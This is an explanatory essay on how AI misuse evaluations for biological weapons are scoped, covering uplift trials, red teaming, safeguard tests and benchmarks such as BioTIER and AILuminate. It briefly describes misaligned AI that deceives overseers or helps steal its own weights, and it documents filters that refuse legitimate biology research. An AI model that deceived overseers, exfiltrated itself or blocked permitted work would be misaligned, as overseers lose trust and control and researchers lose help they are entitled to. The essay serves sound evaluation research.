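# Whether AI safety evaluations should test for misuse such as help with biological weapons, and how their scope decides what they find

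## What a misuse evaluation is, and what its scope fixes

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test that gives evidence about the harm an AI system could do. Developers test their models before release and often afterwards, and government institutes and independent researchers test them too. Some evaluations test for failures that hurt the people the system is meant for. Others test what a person who wants to cause harm, such as someone seeking a biological weapon, could achieve with it. Evaluators disagree about how much effort to devote to malicious users, and part of that disagreement is about what a given test can observe.

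Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as cloning a voice to trick a family into sending money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad survey of research on general-purpose AI, lists misuse alongside malfunctions, in which a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, and systemic risks, which arise from deployment across a whole society.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides the field more finely, by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, as when it gives human overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong. Mistakes involve no adversary, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs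 maintenance. The fourth group, structural risks, covers harms from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, where no single one is at fault. Shah and colleagues sort risks this way because the remedies differ. In their view, ordinary safety engineering, including testing, works well against mistakes, but a human adversary looks for whatever the engineers forgot to test. Real cases can fall into more than one group, such as their example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

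### The usability framing and the threat framing

Under the usability framing, an evaluator judges a system's safety by how it behaves for people who use it as its makers intended. Errors such as invented facts, faulty code and bad medical advice count against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of the medical questions. Over-refusal, which means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, also counts against the system. Many legitimate requests in biology could be refused this way. Developing an antivenom, for example, requires discussing venom.

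Under the threat framing, the evaluator judges safety by what a person who wants to cause harm could achieve with the system. The value of an answer can then depend on who uses it. A clear and correct explanation of a laboratory procedure serves a student well but could also help an attacker, and the evaluator can't tell from the text alone which of them would be using it.

Most evaluation programmes mix the two. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) combines 61 "Routine" tasks, adapted from published life-science research, with 46 "Red-Team" tasks, which are fictional requests that look like research but conceal a biological hazard. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) proposes judging a biology assistant by four measurements: its accuracy on ordinary research questions, its accuracy on hazardous ones, how often it interferes with legitimate work, and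 how well it tells risky requests from harmless ones on the same subject. He keeps these separate because, in a combined score, an improvement in one can hide a loss in another.

### Two beginnings in 2023

Researchers were already testing language models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed also testing them for extreme risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper, by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, argued that developers should find out whether a model has capabilities that could do such harm and whether it has a propensity to use them harmfully. As a rule of thumb, it proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm,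 assuming that somebody misuses the model or that it is misaligned.

They left out the harm that models do by performing important tasks incompetently, because they thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness suited it best. In effect, this limited the new evaluations to misuse and misalignment. They also warned that evaluators would not foresee every pathway to extreme harm, and that good results could create a false sense of security.

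A month later, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described an exercise from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Dual-use knowledge and tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.) Three groups of three to four people, none with graduate training in the sciences, had one hour to try to get GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bard and other chatbots to guide them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic. Each group then reported what it had found. Soice and colleagues concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, though they conceded that no chatbot could yet reliably walk a beginner through the whole process. They called for outside experts to evaluate new large models before release.

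Their methods section describes the work as a "qualitative classroom exercise" without replicated prompts or detailed records. The exercise's scope also limited what it could show in two ways. It had no control group, an omission that *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) singles out because, without a group that had only the internet, nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. It also stopped at planning, so it could not show whether any participants would have managed the laboratory work.

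### Five choices that fix what a test can find

Scope means the choices that determine which harms an evaluation can detect. Every evaluator makes the following five choices, even if nobody writes them down.

Much of the work on misuse evaluations concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), where chemical risks have had less attention than biological ones. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues want evaluators to begin with capabilities that could lead to pandemics, because the damage from a toxin or a non-transmissible pathogen is more limited. They acknowledge that traditional biosafety practice gives more attention to smaller, more common accidents. Tests that cover only pandemic capabilities can miss a model's ability to help with an attack that kills many people using an agent that does not spread.

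The evaluator then needs a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what skills and resources they have, what route they take and what they want to achieve. The choice of attacker matters a good deal because researchers still dispute whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or mainly lets beginners do what they couldn't before. A trial on novices may not show how much the same model helps a trained virologist.

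An evaluation's scope also determines which steps of an attack it tests. A threat chain is the sequence of stages from choosing a weapon to using it. Peppin and colleagues stress that getting information is usually an early stage, after which the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. An evaluation that tests only one stage can miss both an obstacle that would stop the attacker later and help that the model gives at other stages.

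The baseline is what the comparison group uses instead of the model being tested, such as internet search or an older model. Evaluators need it to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of tools already available. The wrong baseline can hide a real change. If the comparison group has last year's model, the trial measures only what this year's model adds, however large the combined increase from both models is.

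Finally, an evaluation can test a model with its safeguards on or off. These include its training to refuse, filters on requests and answers, and account monitoring. With the safeguards on, a test can miss an ability that returns as soon as somebody gets round them. Turning them off can overstate how much of that ability an ordinary user would reach.

### What each kind of test observes

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, has published a taxonomy that sorts biosafety evaluations by method and by domain. The three methods are benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. The four domains are a model's general scientific knowledge, its scientific reasoning (such as reading a graph or reviewing a literature), its hazardous biological knowledge, and its ability to automate parts of the work. The Forum further divides hazardous knowledge into six stages of a threat chain: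 ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. Amplification means using a model to magnify the social effects of an attack. The taxonomy also includes safeguard evaluations, a class that spans the domains. In practice, the tests fall into five kinds.

Question benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, with an answer key or grading scheme, that test whether a model can produce or pick out a correct answer. Evaluators can easily repeat them and compare models. They don't measure what happens when a person tries to use the answer, or any harm that builds up over a long exchange, a limit that Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. A benchmark of hazardous knowledge therefore works best as a rule-out test. A model that fails it probably lacks the dangerous ability, but a pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Even a failure needs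 careful interpretation, because a model can fail for lack of good prompting. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step significantly raised its performance.

In expert red teaming, specialists act as attackers, probing the model and changing their approach as they learn from its responses. This lets them find weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss. Vaccaro and colleagues object that most such exercises end as soon as the model produces harmful content. The exercises therefore don't show whether a user could act on that content, and the reports rarely compare it with what a motivated person could find by ordinary search.

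In agentic tasks the model does the work itself, using files, software and sometimes laboratory equipment. Showing that it can carry out a step is a stronger finding than showing that it can describe one. The Forum's taxonomy draws the same distinction between automation and knowledge. But agentic tasks leave out the human attacker, whose clumsiness and misunderstanding might have spoiled the attempt.

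Human uplift trials put people back in. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources available to the comparison group. In the usual design the evaluator assigns participants at random to one condition or the other. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

If 10 people in 100 complete a task with ordinary tools and 30 in 100 complete it when they also have the model, U is 3. If nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a novel capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. The ratio should be reported with the raw numbers, because a rise from 1 percent to 3 percent gives the same U as a rise from 30 percent to 90 percent, and in a small trial the comparison group may score zero by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for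 a third condition, in which the model works alone. If it does as well alone as with a person, the person was probably just passing its answers along.

Uplift trials come closest to answering the question behind the threat framing, but law and ethics prevent them from testing it directly. A researcher who studied real weapons work, or published the results, might break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Participants therefore usually attempt proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, and someone has to argue that success at the proxy tasks predicts success at the dangerous ones.

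Safeguard evaluations test whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop harmful use. According to Shah and colleagues, a developer uses a capability evaluation, usually run with refusals reduced or removed, to find out whether safeguards are necessary, and an attack on the finished system to find out whether they are sufficient. A real attacker may work much harder than a hired tester, so Shah and colleagues give their testers an advantage, such as full knowledge of the defences.

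The simplest measure of a safeguard is its refusal rate, but this can mislead because a system that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful requests. Mahato therefore subtracts the rate of intervention on harmless questions from the rate on matched risky ones, so that blanket refusal scores zero. He tested two safeguard configurations on 104 matched pairs of biology questions. Both intervened more often on the risky questions, but they also intervened on more than 20 percent of the harmless ones, which exceeded his limit. An answer labeled as an intervention may still contain the useful content if the safeguard only added a warning or deleted part of the answer, and none of the automated graders Mahato tried could reliably determine whether it did.

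### A biology assistant, evaluated twice

Suppose a company sells an assistant to university and hospital laboratories. The assistant answers questions, does calculations, reads data files and helps staff find out why an experiment failed. The company evaluates it once under each framing. The example and all its figures are invented.

| | Usability framing | Threat framing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the assistant serve laboratory staff safely? | Could a beginner get closer to a biological weapon with it? |
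| Test sets | 400 routine questions and calculations with known answers; 100 legitimate requests that mention toxins or pathogens | 200 questions on hazardous knowledge; one harmless laboratory procedure as a proxy task; open-ended attacks on the finished product |
| Participants | 40 technicians and biologists, at their usual work for two weeks | 120 adults without laboratory training, half with the internet alone and half with the internet and the assistant, its refusals switched off; 8 biosecurity specialists as a red team, with safeguards on |
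| Pass criteria | At least 98 percent correct; no error that reviewers think could injure someone; at most 5 refusals of legitimate requests | Either a hazardous-knowledge score below half the specialists' average, or a U whose 95 percent interval lies wholly below 2; in addition, no useful help to the red team in 40 hours |

In three of the 400 routine answers, the assistant misplaces a decimal point when it converts units for a diagnostic test. It meets the 98 percent threshold but still fails, because reviewers judge that a hospital could send an infected patient home because of such a result. The threat evaluation has no item on diagnostic tests, so it does not detect the error. If the same error had occurred in the proxy task, it would have hindered the participants, lowered U and made the assistant look safer.

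For the other harm, the assistant scores too well on hazardous knowledge for the company to rule out danger, so the result depends on the trial. Three of the 60 beginners with only the internet complete the proxy procedure, compared with 12 of the 60 who also have the assistant. U is 4, and the assistant fails. It helped people get past failures that normally make beginners give up, and a beginner with bad intent could expect the same help. The usability evaluation records that patient troubleshooting as excellent service. Neither evaluation measures what the assistant does for a trained virologist or for someone who wants a chemical weapon, because the company put neither in scope.

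The benchmark by Wintermute and colleagues is a partial counterpart. They ran 16 combinations of model and agent software on Routine tasks, which are legitimate research, and Red-Team tasks, which conceal hazards. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the Routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the Red-Team tasks, and nearly every combination refused the Routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had reasoned about the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40 percent of Routine tasks and the model declined another 4 percent. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to surface vocabulary.

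The task design partly explains that pattern. The Routine tasks came from published papers and kept words like "pathogen", while the experts who wrote the Red-Team tasks avoided such words and hid the hazard in attached data. The low refusal rates on the Red-Team tasks therefore show how seldom current systems detect a disguised danger, not how they respond to a person who asks openly. Because no human participants tried to use the answers, the benchmark cannot measure uplift. Wintermute and colleagues set no pass mark for refusals, arguing that an open consumer assistant should not have to meet the same standard as a restricted platform for verified scientists.

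## The case for testing what a malicious user could do

People who want developers to test for misuse before release argue that a pandemic would do so much harm that even a small chance of causing one matters. They rarely claim that a biological attack is likely, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a post by the AI company's Frontier Red Team about large language models (LLMs), puts such attacks among low-probability, high-impact risks. Supporters of testing also argue that tests that start after release may come too late, and that tests on ordinary use almost never include an attacker. They conclude that a developer cannot decide which safeguards its model needs until it has measured what the model could do for an attacker.

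### A small chance of a very large harm

Anthropic also investigates fraud, malware and influence operations, but it gives two reasons for worrying more about biology. A virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects, while most other weapons do their damage locally. The materials are also easier to get, since synthetic DNA costs less than it did and standard kits and laboratory machines are easy to buy. Lack of know-how is therefore a larger part of what still stops an attacker, and a chatbot, unlike a website, can supply that know-how by answering questions when somebody is stuck.

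Some invented figures show how the severity argument works. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone starts an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, the same as from a product fault that reliably kills 1,000 people a year. Whether a test is worthwhile, though, depends on how many deaths it would prevent. If a new model doubles the yearly chance to 2 in 10,000, and testing leads to safeguards that remove half of the increase, the test saves 500 expected lives a year. If the model adds only a hundredth as much risk, the test saves five.

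Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) counts a few dozen fairly small biological attacks since 1970 and reports that most experts still think a major catastrophe unlikely. Dozens of experts also told the newspaper that AI and several other recent technologies have meaningfully raised the risk. The short list of past attacks is weak evidence either way. Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points out that nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities prevented and how many the plotters gave up as too difficult. The Greek news site Enikos reported his remark from a later New York Times analysis. In the same analysis, the Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy judged that today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biosecurity risk. Anthropic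 concedes that its staff disagree about the size of the risk and about whether anyone can estimate it. The severity argument is therefore a good reason to find out how much a model adds to the risk, though it doesn't show how much.

### Ranking harms by consequence

Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to start with capabilities that could lead to pandemics, because testing a model for its contribution to every possible biological accident or crime would be a huge task. They would focus first on harms that grow by themselves. A pandemic makes people ill, strains hospitals and forces governments into containment measures that do harm of their own. They give the same priority to outbreaks that could spread as widely among animals or plants.

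They would also test for capabilities instead of working from a list of named pathogens. An evaluator would ask, for example, whether a model can help make a pathogen more transmissible. They admit that lists are easy to follow, but a test built on one can miss an agent that nobody has thought of yet, and passing it can make people less watchful. Their argument draws on a 2006 report by the US National Academies, which concluded that it is futile to predict exactly how future terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology.

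An earlier version of their argument covers accidents as well as malicious use. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) say it is not enough to ask whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning". They want to know whether it makes high-consequence harm more likely "regardless of human intent". A well-meaning scientist who creates a dangerous virus with a model's help, and then lets it escape, would count as much as a terrorist. So someone who thinks bioterrorists are extremely rare could still accept their ranking.

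### Why testing after release can come too late

The damage may be impossible to undo. Pannu and colleagues warn that once a large-scale biological harm has begun, there may be little opportunity to stop it. OpenAI takes the same view in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, where it rejects waiting to see whether a biological attack happens before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

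When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and alter them, and the developer can't recall the copies. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that built a model of DNA sequences and, for safety, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Within a few weeks of the model's release, other scientists had undone this safeguard by training the model further. If a test had found a dangerous ability then, it would have been too late to withdraw the model.

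The argument is weaker for a model available only through its developer's own service, because the developer can still add filters and close accounts. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and older versions often stay available after a company has strengthened the safeguards on newer ones.

Governments set up their own testing bodies partly for this reason. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 to evaluate leading models, particularly for chemical, biological and cyber capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The United States founded a similar institute, and in October 2024 the White House directed the Department of Defense to pursue classified evaluations of models' capacity to worsen deliberate biological threats. Anthropic says it has benefited a good deal from voluntary pre-release testing with the British institute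 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because governments know things about attackers' plans and intentions that companies don't.

### How seldom ordinary use contains an attacker

Suppose that one conversation in 10 million is a serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon, and that an evaluator reads a random sample of 100,000 conversations. The chance that the sample contains at least one attempt is

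1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of catching one, the evaluator would need a sample of about 30 million. The rate is invented, but in reality it's probably not zero. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of trying to extract a lethal toxin for a terrorist attack, and a lead investigator told The New York Times that he had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already available online.

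Rarity also makes average figures misleading. A product that mishandles only 1 conversation in 100,000 could still mishandle every attempt at a weapon, because at the assumed rate those attempts are a hundred times rarer than the errors. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI made a similar point about safeguards. He asked for "near perfection" in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), and Futurism quotes him as saying that even "one in 100,000 performance" would not be enough.

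Even if the sample includes a misuse attempt, the attempt still has to be recognizable. If a filter wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, then among 10 million conversations a reviewer has to distinguish the one real attempt from about 10,000 false alarms.

The arithmetic rules out random sampling and trials that recruit only typical users. A company can still look harder at accounts that its filters or other signals pick out, but only after release. Before release, evaluators can deliberately include an attacker in the test, through red teaming or an uplift trial. They then learn what an attacker could achieve, but not how many attackers there are.

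### Adding protections once danger can't be ruled out

Anthropic's decision about its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a misuse test can determine safeguards. The company's policy bases a model's protections on what the model can do. One level of protection, AI Safety Level 3, includes measures to stop a model from assisting with certain work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to prevent theft of its weights. Anthropic had found that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need this level, but Opus 4 did clearly better on the key evaluations. Anthropic reported that it had not established whether Opus 4 needed the protections but could no longer rule out that it did, so it applied them as a precaution.

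Part of the evidence came from controlled trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the written plans, but the trials did not test whether participants could carry them out. Anthropic reports that participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer mistakes that would make the plan fail. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, had found no statistically significant difference.

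Anthropic's rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. This makes sense if a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do 1,000 times as much harm as protecting a harmless one. Protecting a model is then the better choice whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 1,001, which is far too low for an evaluator to call it proof of danger.

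The measurement also let Anthropic block less. Its new filters were meant to stop only a narrow class of harmful information, and by September 2025 it had applied them only to the Opus 4 family, the models it could not rule out as a meaningful help to an attacker. Without such evidence, a company would have to guess, and might leave a dangerous model unfiltered or block biologists' questions to a harmless one.

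### What chatbots told scientists in April 2026

In April 2026, The New York Times described more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists, some of whom test models for AI companies, had shared with it. The chatbots gave organised advice on obtaining materials, making biological weapons and releasing them in public places, and some suggested ways to avoid detection.

In one account, a pre-release test was at least partly effective. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, was testing an unreleased chatbot for its maker when it produced an unrequested plan for an attack, answering questions that he "hadn't thought to ask". The company then added some safeguards, which Relman considers insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who supplied several of the conversations, argues that companies depend on such experts: "Anything where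 there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix."

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google added that its biologists had reviewed the chats with an earlier version of its Gemini model and found the information publicly available and not harmful. That defence implies that the chats gave users little they couldn't have found without the model. The transcripts can't settle this because, like the 2023 classroom exercise, they have no comparison group. Public information can still be hard to find, check and combine when it is scattered across sources.

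The newspaper also showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke, who has co-written work with Pannu, called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus and worried more about experienced people using AI. If Palacios is right, Anthropic's 2025 concern with people with only basic scientific training leaves out the more worrying users.

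### The cases Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence about its own platform. Its account is more mixed than the headline of Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, which suggests that the company stopped the work.

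The filters clearly blocked the original requests only in the first case. The user there wanted help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, which a military institute would carry out. Anthropic investigated and closed the accounts, but the operator of the platform behind them returned within days, and Claude later helped edit the project's research papers. In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the researcher to its weakest ones, and the company judges that the help was mainly clerical.

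The other three met little or no resistance. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to write a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The filters let it through because the project's stated aim was to study how to weaken a virus. Two researchers designing toxins and venom-based compounds also worked largely unimpeded. Anthropic had built its filters to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, but these were trained scientists working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

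Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm or present the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the virus research into a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, went further and called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Outsiders can't check either reading, because Anthropic withheld the institutions, the countries and many technical details.

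The cases nonetheless support the point about rare attackers. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science. Someone reading a random sample would have had little reason to look closely at any of them. The cases also show a gap in the 2025 evaluations, which concentrated on novices. Anthropic now argues that no filter can reliably infer a scientist's intent from technical questions, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. Some critics take the same difficulty as a sign that safety isn't a property of models.

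### The objection that precaution has no stopping rule

A critic can accept all four steps and still object that they would justify any test. Someone can always imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh its improbability, and no test can prove that a model is harmless, so "we can't rule it out" may be true of every future model.

Biology makes this objection harder to answer, because the decisive experiment is off limits. Steph Guerra of RAND, a US research organisation, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that "you can't test biology end to end". Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks for AI companies, adds that a jump in cyber capability is easy to detect, but detecting one in biology usually takes slow and expensive laboratory experiments. Anthropic has meanwhile expanded its precautions. Its 2025 filters covered a narrow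 class of information, but by September 2026 its leading model, Claude Fable, was handing most biology and chemistry requests to an older model.

A reply can draw on Pannu and colleagues, who want evaluators to use "a scalpel rather than an ax". Evaluators would test for the worst harms first, and decide before the test how much added capability would be unacceptable and what the developer would then do. Pannu and colleagues also insist that measurement is neutral. If most biological models turned out to lack the dangerous capabilities, that would be useful to know, and research with those models could go ahead without undue restriction.

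This answers part of the objection. Evaluators can use a ranking to decide where to begin, and a threshold fixed in advance can end a line of testing, provided that a model can pass it. "Could not rule out" is too loose to end testing, because any remaining doubt satisfies it. The threshold of 1 in 1,001 in the earlier example would be precise enough, but a trial with a few dozen participants can't measure a probability that small. A more practical rule would be to drop any test whose result would not change a decision. For instance, a developer that already restricts biological requests to vetted scientists learns little from another quiz on hazardous knowledge. It could instead test how its model helps an expert or someone who wants a chemical weapon.

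## The case for testing ordinary use first

The case for testing ordinary use first starts from the fact that nearly all of a product's users are legitimate, and evaluators can observe and count the harm that reaches them. Refusals deprive biologists and physicians of useful help, while testing for help with weapons takes scarce expertise and creates material that is itself hazardous. Each of these arguments has supporters, but they generally want developers to test for misuse as well. The strongest version of the case therefore combines their arguments, and no single supporter has stated it as their own position.

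### Harms that evaluators can count

Suppose an evaluator checks 10,000 answers from a medical assistant and finds 100 serious errors. The error rate is 1 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 percent. If the developer retrains the model and the next 10,000 answers contain 50 errors, the evaluator can tell that the change helped. Nobody can check a misuse estimate this way. In the earlier invented example, the two estimates of the lives saved by testing were 500 and five, and a year without an epidemic would be consistent with both.

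Most of what biologists ask about is harmless too. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) note that only a tiny fraction of the knowledge in tens of millions of published biomedical articles could help someone cause a catastrophe. Although they work at SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, they want models to keep answering the vast majority of biology questions.

However, being easier to count doesn't make a harm larger, and the random sampling that finds ordinary errors almost never finds an attacker. The argument for testing ordinary use first is more convincing when it is about returns on effort. A developer with only a few evaluators can predict what another week of testing for medical errors will achieve, but would only be guessing about weapons misuse.

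### What refusals cost biologists and physicians

Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were trying to work with information about hantavirus during an outbreak, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. According to the same report, OpenAI executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the models.

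Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to do good, yet Fable still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Claude Opus 5. The company concedes that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". It had already spent several weeks rewriting its filters' rules with advice from experts, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. A safety margin still blocks some low-risk questions. This could also hinder doctors, who need toxicology to treat poisoned patients.

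Some scientists worry that tighter limits would slow drug discovery, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The New York Times. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher, used an AI system called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. He said that newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer, but that they could also create new toxins. A filter strict enough to block toxin design could easily block the cancer research too. *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, a first-person post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same problem for vaccine research. Its author calls the safeguards important but asks whether a model could ever tell that a user means well.

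These accounts make it likely that refusals do some harm, but none of them measures it. Nobody reports how long the hantavirus researchers were held up, or whether another tool gave them what they needed. Marshall and colleagues list the real-world harm to scientists among the questions they still have to answer.

### Tests that few people can write or check

SecureBio's benchmark BioTIER uses 542 questions and requests about biology to test when a model refuses. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote them all by hand, and each item had to pass three rounds of expert review. A benchmark of routine arithmetic for laboratory staff would take much less work to write and review.

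Testing for weapons misuse can also create the hazard it is meant to measure. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small human trial that the company ran before releasing Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. An outside firm and two further specialists wrote a 14-item scoring guide. They left out several key indicators of success so that the guide couldn't help an attacker. This protects the public but weakens the test, because nobody scores the missing steps.

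An evaluator who finds an ordinary error, such as a misplaced decimal point, can publish it, but results from misuse tests are harder to check when details are kept secret. In the BioTIER study, a single theme accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the dangerous requests that each of the four most cautious models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models tested answered every request in it. Marshall and colleagues withhold the name of the theme for safety, so outsiders can't tell whether the models missed something serious or the specialists made a questionable judgment about what counts as dangerous.

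But scarce expertise is also a reason to share tests. SecureBio offers BioTIER to developers before they release a model, and Reflection AI could run it on Beam without recruiting 15 specialists of its own.

### Whether "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes an attack

Evaluators could use an idea from product-safety law to extend ordinary-use testing beyond the instruction manual. A manufacturer has to consider what people predictably do with a product, such as standing on a chair to reach a shelf. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies this idea to AI. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

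Ordinary use includes careless use. For example, if a company sells an assistant for planning experiments, some hospital technician will probably use it to interpret a patient's test results.

It is less clear whether the definition covers deliberate attacks. It doesn't mention intent, so on a literal reading it includes any predictable malicious use. A developer that has published a threat model about beginners who seek biological weapons could hardly claim not to have foreseen them. But the Act's explanatory text uses the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour", which the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive applies to people who ignore a machine's instructions. Asking a chatbot for a scam letter is readily predictable in that sense, but a trained virologist hiding a project's purpose for weeks is much less so. The explanatory text uses a different term, "intentional misuse", when it discusses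 the risks of the most capable general-purpose models, including help with weapons.

The product-safety idea therefore covers careless use and probably common, crude kinds of malicious use, but it is a weak basis for testing what a skilled attacker could do. It also works best for products with a narrow purpose, and a general chatbot has almost no specific intended use for a user to depart from.

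### What AILuminate mixes and what it leaves out

MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, has built a test that draws on both framings. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, including self-harm, defamation and "indiscriminate weapons", a category that combines CBRN weapons with high-yield explosives. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, and developers can use a practice set of the same size to look for problems beforehand.

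The prompts simulate two types of user. The "naive" type is a malicious or vulnerable person who asks for hazardous content directly, and the "knowledgeable" type also understands a little about how AI safeguards work. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an earlier version that also simulated a typical adult with no harmful aim, but version 1.0 leaves this user out. Like the usability framing, version 1.0 covers people who might come to harm through a chatbot, but it doesn't test whether the chatbot does a technician's or a student's work well.

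An acceptable answer about weapons may describe them and discuss how people have made or used them, but it may not enable, encourage or endorse making one. Graders allow general information of the kind a search engine returns. They mark an answer as a violation if it goes beyond common knowledge in a way that would enable a crime, even when the user shows no bad intent. Combining available information into a plan of action counts as going beyond common knowledge. In April 2026, AI companies replied that their chatbots had only repeated public information. By this standard, that reply would not be enough if a chatbot had organised the information into a plan.

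The overall grade depends only on the percentage of answers that violate the rules:

score = violating answers ÷ all answers × 100

The top grade, "Excellent", requires a score of no more than 0.1 percent. The other four grades depend on how the score compares with that of a reference system, built from the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. A chatbot that refused every prompt would score zero and earn an Excellent. So would one that gave 11 unacceptable answers about weapons and no others, because 11 in 12,000 is about 0.09 percent. The separate weapons grade would be based on the rate for weapons prompts alone, 1.1 percent, so it would be more useful to a buyer who cares about weapons.

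Version 1.0 leaves out long conversations and expert attackers, and Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. It also leaves out much of what matters to ordinary users. Graders check medical advice for a disclaimer but not for accuracy, so an answer that gives the wrong dose can pass if it recommends seeing a doctor. The test could therefore miss the kind of harmful medical answers that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

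### How BioTIER serves both framings

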